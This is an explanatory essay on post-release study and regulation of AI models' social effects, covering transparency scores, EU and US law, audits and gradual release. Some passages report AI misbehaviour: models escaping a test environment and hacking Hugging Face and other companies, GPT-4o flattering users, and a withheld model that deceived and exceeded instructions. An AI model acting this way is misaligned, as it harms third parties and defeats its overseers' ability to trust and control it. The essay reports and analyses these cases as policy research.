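Wan and colleagues describe the fall since 2024 as a reversal of progress. That is partly true, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the test had also become harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, so the researchers had to compile the other six from public information.

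Companies were particularly secretive about what happens after release. On average they satisfied 25% of the indicators on usage data, 29% of those on impact and 43% of those on monitoring. OpenAI satisfied one of the seven impact indicators, Anthropic and Google two each, and xAI none.

A developer could earn full marks on the seven impact indicators and still tell outsiders little about effects in Winner's sense. Six of them cover who uses the model, including which products contain it, how many people use those products, what share of use comes from businesses, and which companies and governments are the biggest customers. The seventh covers whether the developer has published an assessment of the model's benefits. No indicator requires an assessment of the harm the model has done in use. Wan and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about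 effects on mental health, a subject for which the index has no indicator.

The researchers also give credit to a company that admits it lacks some information and names whoever has it. This is sensible because it discourages bluffing, but it means a company can score high while knowing very little. IBM scored 80% on usage data and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, scored 100%, though both say they lack key information from the companies that deploy their models.

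### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores attract customers, whereas publishing a risk makes it easier for someone harmed by the model to sue. A study of harm in actual use could cause a company even more trouble. Facebook's research on teenage girls embarrassed the company when it leaked, and a court can order a company to hand over such research. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents rely partly on scores from OpenAI's own moderation system.

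A company that doesn't study its product's effects still takes a legal risk, because courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a danger it ought to have discovered. But the company can at least dispute whether it should have known about the danger, which it can no longer do once its own study has found it.

Pratt and Tanjaya also attribute companies' silence to trade secrets and scrutiny from the market. Competitors can learn from usage figures which customers are worth pursuing. A company that publishes alone also attracts all the attention. When OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of planning suicide, journalists wrote about more than a million suicidal ChatGPT users a week, while rivals that had released no comparable figure avoided such coverage. Companies may be more tempted to stay silent if they sell advertising. Zoë Hitzig, another co-author of OpenAI's usage research,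 resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them later.

Developers also have commercial reasons to be open. A developer that studies its users can fix faults before customers leave, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o, which flattered its users. Customers sometimes demand information, too. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think this is because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks for assurances. A person who downloads a chatbot has no such bargaining power. And business customers mostly want to know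 whether the training data was legal and the model is secure, which has little to do with effects on users, such as whether their staff are losing writing skills.

Companies may also publish to influence regulation or prepare for it. Those that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11.2 points higher than those that hadn't. The researchers think the code came out too late to have caused this, so the difference probably reflects which companies choose to sign. They do credit the code with one substantive change. Google added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers in its safety policy, matching a category in the code.

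### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties on developers. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

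The code of practice sets out what this involves. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. By late 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, using sources such as user feedback and reporting channels, and to give independent evaluators free access. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, including mental health.

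A hospital admission for psychosis after weeks of talking to a chatbot could therefore count as a serious incident, if the developer heard about it and thought its model was probably involved, but a slight increase in loneliness could not. The general duty to assess systemic risks might cover more, because the code lists public mental health as an example of something to consider. But the four categories of risk that developers must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which does not fit well with a model that flatters people because they gave flattering answers a thumbs-up.

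For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) says this makes Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The evaluation unit is small, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about four times the size of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team when The Verge counted it.

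Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the office has also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers. Anyone can use the public channel, but only to allege that a developer has broken the law, so someone who thinks a chatbot has changed their marriage would have to explain which article the developer violated.

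Early enforcement has concentrated on AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. In the later RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's reporter adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

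Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, although lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November. Lawyers can argue over whether a developer must report even a break-in at another company, so a slow change in how people make friends is unlikely to count as a reportable incident.

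### California and New York

In the United States, developers' duties come mostly from state laws. Each state in the table has one law for frontier models and another for chatbots that people treat as companions. The table shows these laws as enacted, beside the European rules.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties after release | Does it reach ordinary effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Assess systemic risks; report serious incidents | Barely: a large-scale risk to mental health could qualify |
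| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or later | Monitor the system in use; report serious incidents | Partly, through checks on health, safety and rights |
| California SB 53, frontier models | In force since 1 January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Follow and publish a suicide protocol; remind children to take breaks; count referrals to crisis services | Partly, for suicide risk and children's use |
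| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| New York AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Follow a suicide and self-harm protocol; remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human | Users get reminders, but nobody has to study the effects |

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk, injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would probably not meet the definition, because no single incident would have killed more than one person. The state keeps the reports out of public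 records and is to publish anonymized summaries instead.

SB 243 comes closest to regulating an ordinary relationship between a person and a chatbot. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, which may include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the past year. This count will help check that referrals happen, but it records only what the chatbot did. The law does not require anyone to find out whether the users called the service. A higher count could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at noticing them.

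Regulators can sometimes ask broader questions without a permanent rule. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children. Such an order requires a company to describe the research it has done, but does not require new research.

### Reports from the public

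Outsiders have proposed several ways to learn about effects without waiting for developers. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Jessica Dai and colleagues suggest letting anyone who deals with a particular AI system report an experience that seemed wrong to them. The report need not describe a disaster or prove the system was at fault. Whoever runs the scheme would combine reports over time, look for patterns, and pass what they find to people who can act on it. Incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect striking cases that have already reached the news.

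A related paper by Dai and others explains how to find a group that a system treats unusually badly. Let p be the group's share of users and q its share of reports. The group's rate of harm, relative to the average user's, is

(q/p) × (r/r_G),

where r is the chance that an average harmed user files a report and r_G is that chance within the group. If teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users and 25% of its reports, q/p is 2.5. If they are as likely as others to report harm, they suffer it 2.5 times as often as average. If they are twice as likely to report it, the true figure is only 1.25. Because reports keep arriving, the researchers use a sequential test, which lets an analyst check the data after every report without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. On records of vaccine side effects, the method picked out groups already known to be at higher risk using only a fraction of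 the data.

The scheme has the weaknesses of drug safety reporting and a few of its own. People can report only the effects they notice, and the Turkish students who learned less with ChatGPT did not notice that they had. Organised users could flood the system with reports, as supporters of GPT-4o flooded social media with posts. A useful report about a delusion or a marriage also contains the details a person would least want leaked. The scheme also needs a value for p, which usually has to come from the company under examination.

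### Joining usage records to outcomes

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop propose a larger role for the state. They want to connect information about where companies install a model, how people use the resulting products, and what incidents and other consequences follow. Different organisations now hold these records. A government can require some of them to share what they have, and it already holds tax, health and school records that no developer could obtain.

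If a health ministry knew when each hospital had introduced a model that writes medical notes, it could compare medication errors before and after that date, using hospitals that adopted the model later as a comparison group. This would give it evidence about patients who had never used the model or heard of it. Humlum and Vestergaard did something similar in Denmark, though they had to run their own surveys to find out who used AI.

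The obvious objection is that joining chat logs to medical and tax records would threaten privacy. The combined records would reveal far more than any of them alone, and a government could use them to watch its citizens. Linking records by hospital or district instead of by person avoids much of this danger but hides effects on a few people in each place. The work is also expensive, and a company could still shape the results by choosing which categories of use to report.

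It is also not settled who should collect which information. Pratt and Tanjaya found that without an agreed division of work, organisations tend to hold each other responsible. In a summary of the same report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, they recommend that policymakers draw up plans for national monitoring bodies.

### Auditors and independent researchers

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage founded an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his co-authors propose that outside experts examine a developer's confidential records, check its claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions without revealing its secrets. They describe four levels of assurance, from a brief examination of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The proposal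 covers misuse and theft, as well as social problems such as dependence on AI.

An audit could address unpublished studies better than a survey or a reporting scheme could. An auditor could ask for every study of loneliness that a company had started, and say publicly whether the published ones were representative. But auditors mainly verify claims and compliance with standards, so they would have nothing to check if a company had never made claims about its users' friendships and no standard covered them. Good audits would also be expensive, and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, as happens in accounting.

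Researchers with access to the data could ask questions that neither the company nor an auditor had thought of. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the applicant's independence, funding and data protection arrangements, and then tells the platform to provide the data. The platform can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The research must concern systemic risks, which under this law include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A chatbot comes under these rules only if the Commission designates it, or a service it belongs to, as a very large platform or search engine.

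In Anthropic's pilot, by comparison, the company kept control of the data. That protects users' privacy and puts little burden on outside researchers, but they have to trust that the sample is what Anthropic says it is. A company's description of its data can be wrong. Facebook had given academics a large dataset on how people used its site, and in 2021 an Italian researcher noticed that the figures did not match a report the company had published. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users.

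Users can avoid depending on the company by downloading their own chat histories and giving them to researchers, as many participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues did. This prevents the company from choosing the sample, though volunteers may differ from other users. The chats also mention friends, patients and ex-husbands who never agreed to take part.

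## Is it enough to study effects after release?

Audits, reporting schemes and access to company data would help people learn about models already in use. Winner thinks such research starts too late. Social scientists who assess a technology treat it as a cause and everything that follows as its impact, so they begin work after the technology has arrived. Winner compares them to people who get up after a bulldozer has rolled over them and "carefully measure the treadmarks". He grants that their studies have revealed things people used to overlook.

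Winner is only slightly less critical of researchers who predict impacts in advance. In his example, someone who announces that computers will revolutionise children's education usually implies that schools and families can only prepare for it. He wants people to ask what kind of world they are making, and whether it will give them more room for freedom, sociability, intelligence, creativity and self-government. He thinks a new system starts to change people's roles while engineers are still building it and the first customers are trying it out, so he objects to calling those changes secondary.

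Dots, the agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, raise questions of this sort. The company describes them as always-on and "built to handle everything". For example, if two friends let their agents arrange dinner, is an invitation still a courtesy? Usage data cannot help anyone ask this in advance, because a developer has none until people use the product. Anthropic could report that people ask Claude about sleep at 5 a.m. only after they had started doing so.

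The bulldozer comparison is unfair in one respect. A bulldozer passes only once, but the developer of a hosted model releases a new version every few weeks or months, so a study of one version can influence the next.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches what people do with each one, and uses what it learns to prepare the next. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the main reasons for the policy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without trying things out.

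The policy grew out of OpenAI's experience with GPT-2, a language model whose full version it held back for much of 2019. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company in 2019 expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump, so it treated a weak model with great caution. It now expects a continuous series of models and believes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles* (2026), Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced. But OpenAI had mainly feared malicious use, so GPT-2's harmless release is weak evidence about slow changes in how people live.

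Altman also writes that society and technology "co-evolve", and that this takes time. Winner could agree, since he thinks people and their devices shape each other, but he would ask who decides on the next step.

Two of the best arguments for gradual release come from cases already described. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and users exposed it within days. Winner's own example of television suggests that asking about effects in advance may not help much, because he says people in the 1930s would have laughed at an accurate prediction. He could reply that he is asking people to choose a design, which does not require a correct forecast. But it is hard to choose well without some idea of what each design will do.

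Some effects also appear only when nearly everyone has the technology. A trial of television in a few hundred homes in 1935 might have shown that it kept children quiet, but not how conversation at work changes when everybody watched the same programme the night before. Similarly, a company that stops training junior staff can hire experienced people from its competitors, until the competitors stop training junior staff too. A trial in a single company would not reveal the shortage of experienced people that results when they all stop.

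Patel (2026) makes a newer argument for release in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, wants the public to have the model during that time. He argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should trust them even less when the model is helping to build its successor. He also expects the leading companies to lose interest in releasing their best models, because release takes a lot of work and might provoke the public or the government. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants more questions asked before release, since people can ask very little about a model they have never heard of.

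Patel mainly wants to expose misbehaving models and alert the public, and 90 days might be enough for that. Check Point reported criminal misuse of ChatGPT within 90 days of its release. But the results of the Turkish trial, in which students learned less with a chatbot, came 20 months after the release, and the payroll study of young workers came 33 months after. OpenAI published its safety reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 only 75 days apart. At that pace, it would release about eight more models in 20 months, and could answer any study that took that long by saying the study described an old model.

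Release is also gradual only in the sense that each model may be a modest step beyond the last. The number of users has grown quickly, with ChatGPT going from none to 800 million a week in under three years. By contrast, only a small number of volunteers take a new drug at first, even though its chemistry is new all at once.

OpenAI thinks people are coping well so far. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes how little daily life changed when computers learned to hold a convincing conversation, and predicts that life will still feel surprisingly constant. Winner would not find this reassuring, because he thinks societies change the basic terms of life without appearing to do so. Life would feel normal whether OpenAI or Winner was right, so that feeling is poor evidence for either view.

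OpenAI also compares AI to the car in *Built for broad benefit*, arguing that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts. That is a good argument for safety rules. But a seatbelt protects the driver in a crash without changing how driving interferes with conversation, as in Winner's example of a pedestrian who can't hear an invitation to dinner.

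### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know enough about a technology's effects to justify changing it, other technologies, businesses and habits have adjusted to it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

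Winner makes a similar point in *The Whale and the Reactor*, where he says that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology. One of his examples in the same chapter is the roughly 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Following a biography of Robert Moses, who built them, Winner says Moses wanted to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. Later scholars have questioned this motive, since the parkways were closed to buses anyway. Whatever the motive, raising the bridges after they were built would have taken a long time.

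Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct quickly and cheaply. A hosted model seems ideal by this standard, since OpenAI needed only about a day to roll back GPT-4o. Whether being able to update a model resolves the dilemma depends on how people have arranged their work and habits around that model.

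Suppose that an education ministry can give a tutoring chatbot to every school now, or try it in a few schools first. There is a probability p that it harms learning, at a cost of H per student per year. Otherwise it brings each student a benefit of B per year. Finding out takes t years, and if the news is bad, schools need another L years to change back, during which the harm continues. For each student outside the trial, starting small avoids an expected loss of pH(t + L) and gives up an expected gain of (1 − p)Bt. So the trial is the better choice if

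pH(t + L) > (1 − p)Bt.

If p is 20%, t is two years and schools can change back at once (L is zero), waiting is justified only if the possible harm is more than four times the possible benefit. If schools instead need six years to change back, the harm only has to be greater than the benefit.

Updates keep L short when the fault is in the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot gives away answers too readily, the developer can make it offer hints instead, and every student gets the new version the next morning. But if schools have also dropped essay homework, exam boards have rewritten their papers, and new teachers have trained for the new lessons, the developer cannot reverse those changes, just as it cannot bring back trainees whom employers have turned away. An update might add to the disruption, since schools would have built their lessons around the old behaviour.

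Early on, the ministry can only guess at p, H and B, which is Collingridge's point, but it may have a much better idea of L. Officials may not know whether a chatbot will harm learning, but they know from experience how long it takes to change an exam. People can often tell what will be hard to undo before they know whether they will want to undo it, so Winner's demand that questions be asked in advance is more practical than the television example suggests.

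### What OpenAI examines before release

OpenAI tests its models extensively before release, but few of the tests concern ways of life. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, has about 50 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (whether people can tell from its written reasoning what it is doing). It has about two pages on protections for users under 18.

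Those two pages come closest to Winner's questions. OpenAI trains Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships or engage in romantic role-play with them. If a teenager seems to need support, the model is supposed to encourage them to contact parents, teachers or other trusted people. It should not encourage an exclusive or dependent relationship with users of any age. OpenAI therefore had to decide before release what part a chatbot should play in a young person's friendships.

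However, the tests examine only the model's behavior in conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the emotional reliance test checks for replies that break the company's policies on unhealthy attachment. A model could pass it and still leave a teenager with fewer friends. Many of Astra's other safety tests come from difficult conversations with earlier models. To that extent, OpenAI still relies on studying effects after release, and a problem may have to harm some users before the company has the material to test for it.

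In 2025 OpenAI listed three ways in which AI could go wrong: people could misuse it, it could act against human intentions, or it could disrupt society. Its examples of disruption included greater inequality and shifts in "dominant values and societal norms", which is close to Winner's subject. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of its safeguards from training onwards, describes protection at the release stage in terms of misuse and misalignment.

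Education and jobs appear instead in OpenAI's June public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), under the heading of resilience in a changing world. OpenAI thus tests for misuse and misalignment itself and looks to public policy to help people cope with disruption. This is reasonable, since few people would want its staff to decide how children should learn. But OpenAI's own decision to release a model that writes essays also affects how children learn.

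Formal risk rules support the same conclusion. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covers the same four dangers as the EU's code of practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk by the deaths or damage a single incident could cause, much as California's law defines catastrophic risk. Winner complained in 1986 that people debating technology gave thorough attention only to efficiency and risk.

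### The model that failed its tests

Tests before release can lead a company to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people asked without checking back with them. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a valuable product.

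After the problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a release, and in this case it did. This is evidence that OpenAI's tests affect its decisions about what to release.

But the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's conduct. If it had been perfectly honest and had always stayed within its instructions, it would have passed them, and businesses could have trusted it with more of the work they now give to junior staff. A better result could therefore have sped up the effects on employment that the tests did not measure. Seven weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next Astra model. The report assessed dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

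OpenAI also wants to ask some questions even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI said developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. It has separately backed international standards for deciding when AI development should slow down or stop. Winner would welcome the timing, but the proposed documents cover safeguards, operating rules and investigations of misbehaving models.

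A few outside groups help assess the models. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI, both tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research groups, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with full access, these groups would examine the model. They do not represent teachers, office workers or parents, and nobody has asked them to judge whether a product is good for a school.

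### Giving the public a say

In 2023 OpenAI called for public consultation on major decisions about AGI, and in 2026 Altman wrote that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. OpenAI has funded experiments in democratic decision-making and invited comments on its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the results. In both cases, people could influence how a chatbot answers, but had no vote on whether it should be used in classrooms or to replace trainees.

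Winner has suggested a way for ordinary people to take part in such decisions. In 2003 he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that small panels of citizens, chosen much like juries, should examine the social questions raised by nanotechnology. A law that Congress passed later that year mentioned citizens' panels as one way to consult the public. In 2008 researchers brought together 74 people in six parts of the country to question experts about using technology to enhance human abilities. The participants then wrote nonbinding recommendations.

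Panels on AI would face further problems. A panel might need several months to learn about a model and reach a conclusion, and the developer could replace the model in that time. Companies would not want to show an unreleased product to dozens of strangers. And 74 Americans could hardly represent a chatbot's users in Brazil or India, or people anywhere who lose work because of it. A panel might do better with a question that outlasts any one model, such as whether schools should let children under ten use chatbots at all.

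Participatory design involves the people a technology will affect in designing it. In his 1992 essay on citizenship and technology, Winner praised a Scandinavian project called UTOPIA, in which newspaper workers and computer scientists designed page-layout software together. The workers tried out mock-ups before anyone built the system, so they could influence what their jobs would become. But they belonged to a known, unionized trade, and the software had one purpose. The developer of a general chatbot would have trouble even listing the trades it will affect.

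An organisation considering a chatbot has an easier task, because it knows who the chatbot would affect. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage method that starts with the concerns of people outside the developer. In its example, school leaders, teachers and the local community worry that teachers and students will let a chatbot make their judgments. Evaluators turn this worry into something they can observe, such as whether people stop checking the chatbot's material. They then design realistic tests, watch people use the system, compare what happened with the original concern, and report to the school. Monitoring continues after the school adopts the chatbot.

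Schwartz and colleagues designed the method partly because participatory studies tend to produce local findings that are hard to compare. If many schools measured reliance on chatbots in the same way, they could learn from one another. But the classroom is only an illustration, not evidence that the method would catch a harmful effect in time. The researchers acknowledge that many teams lack the resources to do this work alone. And if a school rejected a chatbot, some of its students would still use one at home.
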